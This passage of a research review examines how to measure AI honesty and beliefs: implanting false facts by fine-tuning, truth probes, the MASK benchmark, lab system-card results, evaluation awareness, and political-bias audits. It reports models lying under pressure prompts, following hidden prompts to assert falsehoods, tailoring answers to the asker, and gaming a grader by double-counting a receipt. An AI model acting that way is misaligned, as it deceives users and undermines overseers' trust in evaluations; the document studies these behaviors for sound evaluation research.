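None of the 24 claims tested concerned a politicized fact as prominent as the cause of global warming. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well how successfully training implanted it. The claim that the sun causes global warming would probably be harder to implant than a false claim about an obscure event, because so much of the training text contradicts it, but easier than the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, which almost nobody defends.

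### When training on a falsehood leaves the belief alone

Whether training changes a belief doesn't depend on its format. Slocum and colleagues also implanted claims by training a model on invented conversations between a user and an assistant. This worked about as well as training on documents when the model learned to predict both sides of the conversation.

They then added an instruction to the conversations telling the model that the facts were false and that it had to pretend otherwise. When they removed the instruction after this training and questioned the model normally, it no longer expressed the false beliefs. A warning that the content was false, without the instruction to pretend, weakened only the claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

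Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction led the model to learn the claims as part of a role, leaving its usual beliefs unchanged. They didn't test that mechanism, but the result fits the studies of persona fine-tuning, in which models learned to speak for a character while their truth readings barely changed. An evaluator who learns that a developer trained a model to deny a fact therefore still doesn't know whether the training suppressed the fact or replaced it, since that can depend on how the examples presented the denial.

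Training can also shift a model's political answers without anyone trying to implant a belief. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 2 13B on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's. The original model described China as an autocracy, while a version trained on scripted articles answered that it was not one and described it as a people's democracy.

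A model can give more favorable answers without changing its beliefs, and Waight and colleagues didn't test whether the new answers survived a challenge or affected later reasoning. But text from state-coordinated media is common in training data. In one open dataset, 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents shared long passages with such media, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Messing, a coauthor of the study, later found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the study.

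### Claims in the prompt that also read as true

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. The probe scored most of these claims as true and the facts they contradicted as false, with the most implausible claims as the main exception. But it did the same for claims that appeared only in the system prompt, and the models often abandoned those claims under scrutiny.

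The most likely explanation is that the probe detects what the model treats as true in the current conversation, as in the studies of premises and roles. Slocum and colleagues conclude that a prompted model "knows" its claims are false. They base this on the collapse under scrutiny and on the stricter probe, which could distinguish most prompted claims from true ones. The standard probe doesn't support their conclusion. They warn that even the stricter probe may be detecting quirks of the training text rather than disbelief. For example, their invented documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages did.

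A different internal measurement gives a different result for prompted claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from a model's middle layers into words the model is inclined to produce. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In an ordinary Qwen3-8B, these words appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false claim. In a model trained on documents about a claim, that claim didn't cause this increase, but other false claims did.

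The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Slocum and colleagues used a larger model and chose the most convincing of 20 prompts for each claim, whereas Sutradhar and Roger gave their model a short statement of the fact. Sutradhar and Roger also measured the ordinary model's reaction mostly on text that another model had written, though they found similar results when the ordinary model was only reading the prompt. A model might treat a claim as true for the purposes of a conversation while still representing it as false, and each study's method might detect only one of the two.

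Evaluators should keep the disputed claim out of the system prompt and the earlier conversation when taking a truth reading. Otherwise, a high score may reflect the prompt instead of the model's training.

### Telling suppression from replacement when the training is unknown

An evaluator usually has only the finished model, but several tests should give different results depending on whether training suppressed a belief or replaced it. These tests are most informative when the fact in question is too specific to guess.

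| Test | If training suppressed the fact | If training replaced the fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the direct question many times | Occasional correct details among evasions and denials | The same false claim nearly every time |
| Ask in other languages | Correct answers where the suppression is weaker | The same false claim |
| Present the false claim as someone else's | The model often calls it false | The model usually accepts it |
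| Ask questions that depend on the fact but don't name it | Reasoning from the true fact | Reasoning from the false claim |
| Challenge the answer | Evasion, repetition or a correct answer | A defense with supporting details |
| Apply a truth probe with neither claim in the prompt | The true claim scores higher | The false claim scores higher |

The language test relies partly on another result from Slocum and colleagues. They trained models only on English documents, but the models expressed the false claims equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. An answer that is correct in English and false in Chinese is therefore more likely to reflect suppression, although differences between English and Chinese training text could also cause this.

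A few specific correct answers are enough to show that training didn't erase a fact, but even consistently wrong answers don't prove that training replaced it, because thorough suppression could also produce them. The evaluator needs positive evidence that the model relies on the false claim. Indirect reasoning is the best place to look, because training a model to deny a fact may not affect a calculation several steps removed from the topic. Defending the claim is weaker evidence, because in the work on emergent misalignment, models also defended false claims whose truth readings had hardly changed.

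Repeating the question also helps rule out the possibility that the model never learned the fact and is making up answers. However, the tests can show only that the model relies on a false claim, not whether it absorbed the claim from its original training text or a developer implanted it later. If the developer has released an earlier version of the model, the evaluator can test whether that version knew the fact.

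Probes need to be tested on prompts left out of training. Frank trained a probe to separate 48 prompts into two groups he had assigned at random. It reached 100 percent accuracy on those prompts, because each came with 4,096 activations to fit, but it did no better than chance on prompts it hadn't been trained on.

Developers could also train against the tests themselves. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for using claims in its prompt without mentioning where they came from. Its scores for belief rose on several tests, but they caution that it may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. Models with implanted facts don't avoid this problem, because, as Smith and colleagues point out, checking whether an implanted belief took hold requires the same methods as testing any other model's beliefs.

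Some models won't fit either column of the table. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. In such cases, the evaluator should report whether the model used the true or the false claim on each test, instead of assigning it a single belief.

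## What honesty evaluations measure on politicized facts

Honesty evaluations usually assign a model a single belief about each fact, because they need something to compare its statements with. Several laboratories use MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in March 2025. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many earlier honesty tests measured accuracy rather than honesty. A model that knows more gives fewer wrong answers, so it looks more honest on those tests even if it lies just as readily.

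### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Every MASK item concerns a proposition with a gap to fill in, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%". The test has four steps:

1. Record the truth, T. The rate was 11.4 percent, so the correct version is "was".
2. Measure the belief, B. Tell the model only that it is a helpful assistant, then ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, record that the model has no belief.
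3. Collect a statement, S, with a *pressure prompt*. This describes a realistic situation in which the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement for an organization that the real figure would embarrass.
4. Have another model read each reply and pick out which version of the proposition it commits to, then compare the results.

The two scores use different comparisons:

accuracy = share of items where B = T

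honesty = 1 − (share of items where S ≠ B)

A reply doesn't count as a lie if it is noncommittal, such as "some people say", or if the model has no belief about the item. Both outcomes raise the honesty score as much as telling the truth does. Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand to check the automated scoring, and the final labels agreed 86.4 percent of the time.

The benchmark has 1,500 items, 500 of them private. According to Scale AI, 27 percent supply the relevant fact in the system prompt and 20.6 percent concern widely documented facts. The rest ask the model to invent statistics, write disinformation, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or stand by an earlier lie. Ren and colleagues kept only prompts that had drawn a deceptive answer from a model, and dropped or rewrote the others. The scores therefore measure how models respond to prompts chosen to produce lies,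 not how often they lie in ordinary use.

### What the scores showed in 2025 and show now

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. The table gives five of their results as percentages. The "neither" column is 100 minus the sum of the first two columns.

| Model | Stated its belief | Contradicted its belief | Neither | Honesty | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
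| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 23.0 |

Llama 3.2 1B got the best honesty score because it rarely had both a consistent belief and a clear answer. When it had both, its answer contradicted its belief about half the time.

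The same problem affects the study's most striking result. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). But larger models have consistent beliefs about more items, so they have more chances to contradict a belief. When Ren and colleagues left out items on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the model as lying if it lied in any run. The evidence that scale alone made models less honest is weaker than the evidence that it didn't make them more honest.

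A single run can also miss items on which a model sometimes lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6 percent of items in one run and on 42.1 percent at least once in ten runs.

Newer Claude models score much higher than Claude 3.7. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 95.4 percent for that model, 90.3 for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Sonnet 4.6. Some of the gain could come from evasion, because the rate doesn't separate evasive replies from truthful ones. Anthropic also uses the public items, which have been online since early 2025.

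### A worked example with 100 politicized facts

Suppose a researcher applies the MASK method to 100 politicized facts. All the numbers here are invented. When asked neutrally, the model is consistently right about 80 facts, consistently wrong about 10 and inconsistent on 10. The researcher then applies pressure by telling the model to play a partisan radio host, and asks the same questions again.

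| Belief when asked neutrally | Facts | Host repeats it | Host contradicts it | Host evades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 80 | 44 | 26 | 10 |
| Wrong | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| None | 10 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

Accuracy is 80 percent. The host contradicts the neutral belief on 29 facts, so honesty is 71 percent. If the researcher counted only the 79 facts where the model had a belief and the host took a position, honesty would be 50 of 79, or 63 percent.

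Comparing the host's statements directly with the truth would mix the two properties. The host gives 32 wrong answers on the 90 facts about which the model had a belief. Of these, 26 contradict what the model said when asked neutrally, and six repeat a mistake from its neutral answers. Three of the 29 "lies" are true statements, because they contradict neutral answers that were wrong.

### Where the comparison breaks down

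Ren and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by excluding items whose truth is subjective or widely debated. They also excluded obvious role-play and prompts that might change a belief by claiming that new evidence had appeared. The cause of global warming is verifiable but widely debated in public, so it's unclear whether they would exclude it. Their rule against role-play would probably exclude the radio host.

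Their answer key is also less suitable for politicized facts. Two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supplied the ground truth, and a person looked up the answer only when the models disagreed. On a political subject, two models trained on similar text could share an error. Such an error would distort the accuracy score but not the honesty score, which doesn't use the ground truth. A researcher could therefore test honesty about a disputed question, such as how much a carbon tax slows growth, without knowing the answer. However, a well-informed model would answer that question with a range of estimates, and a test that expects one consistent figure might record the model as having no belief.

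A more serious problem with the measurement of B is that it treats the default assistant persona's answers as the model's belief. If a developer has trained the assistant to deny a fact, as with the censored Chinese models, the denial can pass the consistency checks. A model that repeats the denial under pressure then scores as inaccurate but honest, even if it still encodes the fact. The two indirect questions give some protection, provided the training didn't also change the answers to them.

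The pressure prompt may also change the model's belief. B₀ is the belief in the neutral conversation, and B₁ is the belief while the model makes its statement. MASK checks whether S differs from B₀, but a lie requires S to differ from B₁. In the worked example, if the host prompt had changed the model's belief to match its statement on nine of the 29 contradictions, only 20 would be lies, and honesty would be 80 percent instead of 71. Truth probes might help measure B₁, but their readings can also shift with a persona.

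MASK can also miss deception, because it checks a single proposition per item. Smith and colleagues describe an item in which an assistant works for a church whose staff know about a rodent infestation. When asked whether the staff knew, the model said yes, then invented reassuring details, including that a pest control company was dealing with it. MASK labeled the reply as not a lie, because the proposition covered only whether the staff knew. Smith and colleagues found low agreement overall between MASK's labels and those of a model that judged the whole conversation.

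Political answers often mislead in this way. Most of Grok's replies to Timoneda's climate skeptics admitted the human cause of climate change but played down the danger. A test of the proposition "humans are the main cause" could score those replies as honest.

### Whether an answer given in character is a lie

Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something one believes to be false with the intent that the listener accept it. Their benchmark, MASK, measures whether a model's statement contradicts its belief, but not whether the model intends to mislead. Instead, it relies on situations where the statement could plausibly deceive someone.

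Smith and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In one MASK item, the model plays a Secret Service agent who knows about a security incident, and the President asks whether the classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and between lines of dialogue it described the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze. Actors and authors also knowingly say false things, but they expect the audience to recognize fiction. On this view, Gemini may have been writing a scene without intending to deceive anyone.

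Ren and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. After GPT-4o answered a pressure prompt, they asked it a follow-up question designed to take it out of its persona and remove the pressure to lie. Its reports of whether it had lied matched their labels in 83.6 percent of cases. This is good evidence that the model could recognize its statements as false, but weaker evidence of intent, because an actor would also admit after a performance that the lines were untrue.

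The dispute is easier to settle for particular cases than for personas in general. What matters is who assigned the character, whether the listener knows about it, and what the answer is for. Consider a denial of human-caused warming in four situations:

| Situation | Who chose the character | Does the listener know? | Closest description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A student practices debating against a skeptic | The listener | Yes | Acting |
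| A campaigner orders a skeptic's column and publishes it as sincere | The user | The user knows, but readers do not | Help with the user's deception |
| A company's hidden system prompt makes its assistant a skeptic, and a customer sincerely asks about the climate | The company | No | A lie to the customer |
| A developer trains the assistant to deny the fact | The developer | No | A lie if the model still holds the fact, an error if it does not |

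In the company's case, the customer asked a sincere question and received an answer that the model could identify as false. The model was following instructions, but that doesn't help the customer. This case should matter most in an honesty test, and it differs from the student's only in what the listener knows. MASK's rules are meant to exclude the student's case, but its single score combines lies told to the user with text written to deceive other people.

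Smith and colleagues look for a still narrower behavior, strategic deception, in which a speaker acts because of the effect on someone else's beliefs. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play might be doing this, or it might just have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest changing what the owner seems to believe and seeing whether the dog changes its behavior. A researcher could test the company's assistant the same way by making the customer a climate scientist who can't be fooled. If the assistant still denied the consensus, the denial would look more like a trained response to a cue than an attempt to persuade, though it would mislead an ordinary customer in either case.

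### How laboratories test honesty

Recent Anthropic system cards, the documents that report a new model's test results, test honesty and accuracy separately. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic measured accuracy with questions on 41 topics that the model had to answer from memory, subtracting wrong answers from right ones and giving no points for abstentions. It measured honesty with 904 prompts from the MASK benchmark. Opus 5 lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, but less often than the other models in the comparison.

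Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a lower MASK honesty rate for this model than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The model was more likely to follow system prompts that asked for claims it had rejected when asked neutrally, including that the moon landing was fake and that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it identified these claims as false but went along with them, partly because it judged the requested response to be "low-harm".

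So the model still knew the facts, but what it would say when instructed had changed. Whether that makes it less honest depends on the audience. If a user takes a hidden persona's false claim about the moon landing as sincere, the user is deceived even if the model classed the claim as harmless. A politicized fact would be a harder test of this judgment, because a model might also class a false statement about crime rates as low-harm even though thousands of voters could read it.

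The same card describes an automated audit with a contrary result, which found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than earlier models. Other models ran about 4,100 investigations, most containing many conversations, and Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1's behavior on dozens of measures. A model can become less likely to deceive users on its own initiative but more likely to do so when instructed. The audit scores these two behaviors separately, while MASK combines them in one score.

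Two of the audit's measures are closely related to politicized facts. One covers refusals and excessive hedging on politically sensitive questions, which MASK would never count against a model. The other covers politically motivated false claims favored by governments with poor records on free speech. Neither measure compares what the model says with what it believes, so a high score for false claims could reflect lies or sincere errors.

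Other developers have adopted similar tests. Smith and colleagues note that xAI used MASK in its draft risk management framework. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models and included a category for dishonesty under pressure. It defined dishonesty as contradicting one's own beliefs with an "explicit or implicit" intent to be believed. Including implicit intent makes it easier to count role-play as lying.

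A model with a good honesty score may still be good at deceiving people. *Lies We Can See* (2026) tested 12 models on MASK and in a game where an impostor has to avoid detection. The researchers expected the more honest models to win less often as impostors, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty and still won about as often as average. The researchers draw no firm conclusion from so few models. The result is compatible with MASK measuring willingness to lie in certain situations, which can be low in a model that deceives well when a game requires it.

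### When the model recognizes the test

All of these results depend on the model treating the test as it would treat real use. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see various system prompts in practice. The models generally judged MASK's prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications, and the more capable models were more doubtful. When asked who would most likely write the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered that it would be an AI safety or machine learning researcher. The questions themselves may have raised this suspicion, but the model rarely gave that answer about real prompts.

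Recognition doesn't have to appear in what a model writes. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. With Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into short plain-language descriptions. In one expense-auditing task, the prompt didn't mention grading, but the tool produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care" just as the model decided to count a receipt twice. Other descriptions suggested that the model recognized that it was inventing facts as it wrote them. Readings like these could eventually help measure B₁, although Anthropic took them from an earlier version of the model and mostly from conversations it had already flagged as concerning.

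*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the most recent figures. Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in what direction, that awareness changed the model's behavior.

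When a model suspects that an honesty test isn't a real situation, it is hard to guess whether its score will be too high or too low. It may be more careful to tell the truth because it thinks it is being graded, which would make the score too high. But if it takes the scenario for fiction, it may think there is nobody to deceive and play the part fully, which would make the score too low. A series of questions about climate, crime and immigration also looks much like a political-bias test, and a model may have learned to answer such tests with particular care.

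### What a sound test would need

An honesty test for politicized facts could keep MASK's comparison of statements with beliefs, but it would need at least seven additions:

1. Settled facts that are awkward for each side, with an answer key that people have checked against primary sources. Results for the two sides should appear separately, because a model that lies only to protect one party can have a good overall score.
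2. Uncontroversial facts under the same pressure, to check that the persona isn't just ignorant about science in general.
3. A broader measurement of B₀. The neutral questions should come in fresh conversations, in several wordings and languages, with tasks that depend on the fact without naming it. These give a trained denial more chances to show itself.
4. A measurement of B₁ inside the pressured conversation. Asking "do you really believe that?" is unreliable, since a model that is keeping up a lie would say yes. A calculation that depends on the fact is better, along with a truth probe trained on cases where the true answer breaks an instruction.
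5. Variation in who assigned the character and what the listener knows. The same denial should appear in a debate exercise that the user requested and under a hidden prompt with a sincere user. Only the sincere user's case should count toward a rate of lying to users.
6. Separate scores for truthful statements, contradictions, evasions and missing beliefs, based on the whole reply. A model that avoids every question about the climate hasn't lied, but it hasn't been candid either.
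7. Matched versions of each item that differ in realism. If honesty is 90 percent in an obviously artificial version and 75 percent in one that resembles real use, the artificial version is a poor guide to what users will get.

Such a test would also need many facts. Suppose two models' true honesty rates are 95 and 90 percent. Treating their results as independent, a researcher would need about 430 facts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Reporting each political side separately would require that many facts for each side. There may not be enough well-documented politicized facts for that, and ten differently worded questions about the same fact don't count as ten facts. A test of 100 facts could still detect a large gap, such as 95 versus 75 percent.

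## What political-bias questionnaires measure

A political-bias audit uses only what a model says, whereas an honesty test compares what the model says with what it believes. In an audit, researchers ask the model political questions and convert its answers into a position on an ideological scale. Most audits place language models on the left, and other researchers have reproduced that result many times. However, the size of the lean, and sometimes its direction, depends on who seems to be asking and which questions they ask.

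### From answers to a position

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a website where people rate 62 propositions from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The site returns two scores between −10 and 10, one running from economic left to economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

The site doesn't publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a model to the resulting coordinates. They found that each coordinate is a sum of fixed amounts assigned to the answers. Eighteen propositions affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one, and one affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average and the social coordinate by 0.47.

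Many researchers use a simpler score. They give the four answers values of +2, +1, −1 and −2, reverse the sign for propositions that the left tends to support, and take the average. Suppose a model strongly agrees both that "the freer the market, the freer the people" and that land shouldn't be bought and sold. It scores +2 and −2, which average to zero. A score near zero can come from moderate views, from strong views that cancel out, or from a habit of agreeing with everything.

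A model that barely responds to the questions can also score near the center without being centrist. Debevc and colleagues tested eight open-weight models and reversed the order of the options and labels, so that a habit such as always picking the first option would average out to zero. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the center, but its individual answers pointed left about half the time, as they would if it had been guessing.

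### How consistently models lean left

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) gave several political tests to 24 models, which averaged −3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) describes two 2023 audits of GPT-3.5 that put it at roughly (−4, −4) and (−3, −5). Both audits forced the model to choose one of the listed options.

The lean also appears without multiple-choice questions. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-plays about subjects such as unionizing a workplace. Three judge models scored the replies from −100 (right) to +100 (left), and one of the judges, Claude, was also among the models being tested. Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero. However, the judges also gave +15.5 to a reply that the researchers had written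 to be balanced, so part of the measured lean probably comes from the judges.

### Changing only who is asking

Audits usually assume that a question is neutral if it contains no information about the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested that assumption in April 2026 on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. It used the Political Compass, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center political typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of American adults. The main experiment collected 30,990 responses.

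The Pew surveys show how Democrats and Republicans actually answered, so Törnberg and Schimmel could measure how far each model was from each party. They used the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many steps along the answer scale separate two sets of answers. When a model gives a single answer, the formula reduces to:

distance = Σ pₖ |k − m| / (K − 1)

Here m is the number of the option the model chose, pₖ is the share of a party's supporters who chose option k, and K is the number of options. In this invented example, the question is how big a problem something is.

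| Option | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Very big | 50% | 10% |
| 2. Moderately big | 30% | 20% |
| 3. Small | 15% | 30% |
| 4. Not a problem | 5% | 40% |

If the model answers "moderately big", its distance from Democrats is (0.50 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) / 3 = 0.25. Its distance from Republicans is (0.10 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.40 × 2) / 3 = 0.40. The item counts as closer to Democrats, as it would if the distances were 0.32 and 0.33.

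When the prompt said nothing about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 percent of the 1,540 Pew questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 most divisive Pew questions and put a sentence about the asker before each one, without changing the question or the options.

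| Asker | Sentence added | Items closer to Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unspecified | None | 70–77% |
| Academic | "I'm an AI audit researcher from a university ..." | Within 5 points of the unspecified asker |
| Progressive Democrat | "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view ..." | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | "As a conservative Republican, I want your view ..." | 14–43% |

When the asker was conservative, the share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and every model was closer to Republicans on most items. On the Political Compass, five of the six models crossed from left to right. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from −1.26 to +0.73 on a scale from −2 to +2. GPT-4o moved from −1.12 to −0.50 but stayed on the left.

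The models moved much less for the progressive asker than for the conservative one. On average, their answers became 0.081 closer to Republicans when a conservative asked and 0.010 closer to Democrats when a progressive asked. The direction of this asymmetry is well supported, since it appeared in all six models and in repeated runs. The eightfold ratio is less reliable because its denominator is close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the progressive asker had no average effect on the models' distance from Democrats. The contrast is also smaller when measured in items, at 10 to 17 points for the progressive asker and 28 to 62 for the conservative.

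### Whether the default lean is accommodation

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models adapt their answers to a presumed asker even when the prompt names none. On their account, a bare multiple-choice question looks like part of a study, so the model infers that a researcher wants a liberal answer and gives one, which the audit then records as the model's own politics.

To check, they took the 30 most divisive questions and asked the models which option "the person asking this question wants to hear." With an unspecified asker, the models picked the Democratic option 75 percent of the time and the Republican one 11 percent of the time. The Democratic share rose to 87 percent for the progressive asker and fell to 19 percent for the conservative one. When asked to describe the unspecified asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or similar figure 94 percent of the time, usually because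 of the multiple-choice format. That would explain why introducing the asker as an academic changed so little.

But a model's account of what the asker wants may not reveal what produced its answer, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge. A model that treated the Democratic option as correct, and assumed that people want correct answers, would give the same report without adapting its answer to the asker. The models also rated the unspecified asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), very near the midpoint. The academic's lack of effect could equally be explained by models ignoring the asker unless the prompt names a party or a political organization.

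A small follow-up experiment is more informative. Törnberg and Schimmel presented the same 30 questions as coming from an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing civics homework. If the lean came mostly from answering as if to an academic audience, attributing the questions to a retiree should have removed much of it. The models' average distance from Democrats was about 0.26 with an unspecified asker, 0.29 with the retiree or the ordinary American, 0.25 with the student, and 0.72 with the conservative Republican. The default lean therefore seems to hold for a range of ordinary askers. The test isn't decisive, because the retiree and the ordinary American were both described as answering a survey, so the models may still have fitted their answers to whoever wrote it.

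The asymmetry isn't conclusive either, because a model with a fixed left lean would also have little room to move further left and a lot of room to move right. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models with the strongest default lean moved furthest for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80), and argue that ideologically committed models should have resisted instead. But a correlation across six models is weak evidence. It is also partly automatic, because if every model ends up in roughly the same place, the ones that start further left have to move further.

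The prompt "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is also ambiguous. It could be read as a request to answer *as* a conservative Republican, in which case the result would reflect an adopted persona. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some instruction-following probably contributed. A cleaner design would reveal the asker's politics earlier in the conversation, as Timoneda did. Some of the systems Timoneda tested mostly declined to take a side on abortion. The six models in the questionnaire study, however, had to reply with a single letter, which may have made them look more accommodating than they are in conversation.

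The experiment gives strong evidence that a default score doesn't predict what a conservative user will see, and weaker evidence about why the default score is on the left. The lean is real under the prompts that auditors normally use, as Törnberg and Schimmel say. They don't claim that it would disappear under a neutral prompt, which they consider hard even to define. One bias in the Political Compass strengthens the evidence for a left lean. By their count, agreement is the right-wing answer to 36 of its propositions and the left-wing answer to 20, so a model that agreed with everything would score slightly to the right.

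### The same models on different instruments

The choice of questions can matter as much as who asks them. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared two Swiss instruments. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire on policy proposals that parliamentary candidates fill in so that voters can compare their own views with the candidates'. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members. The second was a set of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Barmettler asked nine leading models to read the official summary of each proposal and vote yes or no, then compared their votes with the parties' recommendations. Gemini refused 98 percent of the time, so the comparison covered the other eight models.

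On the Smartvote questionnaire, the models generally agreed most with the left and least with the right. The rank correlation between a party's position from left to right and a model's agreement with it averaged −0.77 across the eight models. On the referendums it averaged +0.34, and most models agreed most with parties in the center. The eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire also didn't predict its position on the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

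Part of the change came from models that opposed almost every proposal. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones, so its votes look more like caution about change than ideology. Since left-wing parties recommended change more often, a model that usually votes no will seem to have moved away from them.

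Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when the trade-offs are spelled out in a specific bill. Another possible explanation is that the models remember the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 97.9 percent of the time, and most of those results were probably in its training data. Barmettler replies that knowing who won doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But if the center parties were usually on the winning side, a model that remembered the results would look centrist.

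*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) tested models on another kind of concrete decision, parliamentary votes. The models voted on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. In all three countries, they still agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing parties.

This counts against a general rule that concrete proposals make models centrist, but the two studies differ in several ways. Chen and colleagues tested mostly small, older models, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and showed them each motion's call for action without its reasoning. A tendency to vote yes could also have produced some of the agreement with left-wing parties if those parties supported more of the motions, much as Grok's tendency to vote no affected its Swiss results.

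Chen and colleagues also named a party as the sponsor of each motion without changing the motion's text. Most models became less likely to support a motion when the named party was on the right, and GPT-4o mini did so consistently in all three countries. An audit that mentions who proposed a policy therefore partly measures the model's reaction to the party's name.

Even within one questionnaire, the format affects the score. Debevc and colleagues gave each model the Political Compass in 300 configurations that varied the language, instructions, answer labels and option order. The larger models still leaned toward the libertarian left on average, but changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Letting Qwen models reason before answering moved them 0.33 points further left on the economic axis. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found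 that, on another political quiz, the wording of the prompt significantly affected every score, while the settings that control randomness in the output did not.

These shifts are small next to an economic score of −3.69, so careless formatting is unlikely to have created the common finding. They matter more when an audit ranks models that are a fraction of a point apart. Some wordings have much larger effects on particular questions. One of Debevc and colleagues' prompts told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In conversational tests, it raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by 1.32 steps on a four-step scale, and agreement that astrology is accurate by 1.20 steps. The prompt probably made the model more compliant, and may not have changed its politics at all.

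### Whether a stance survives a counterargument

If a model abandons its position as soon as someone argues with it, the audit score reflects only its first answer. In *Testing Conviction*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) recorded 12 models' answers to the 19 economic propositions of the Political Compass. They then presented the propositions again with arguments for and against, written by another model. They called a stance "true" if it stayed the same and "performative" if it changed.

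The left-leaning models kept their stance in 48 percent of cases, and the right-leaning ones in 58 percent. The researchers had trained some of the right-leaning models to lean that way. The study's abstract gives figures of up to 95 percent, but those measure how often a model avoided taking both a firm left-wing and a firm right-wing stance on the same topic when it played different personas.

Kabir and colleagues suspected that models abandon a stance on topics where they are uncertain. They asked each question ten times, grouped the replies by meaning, and measured how widely the meanings varied. For the best-predicted model, a stance that would change showed more variation than one that would hold in 78 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent for guessing. That fits the idea that some audit answers are little more than one draw from several the model might have given.

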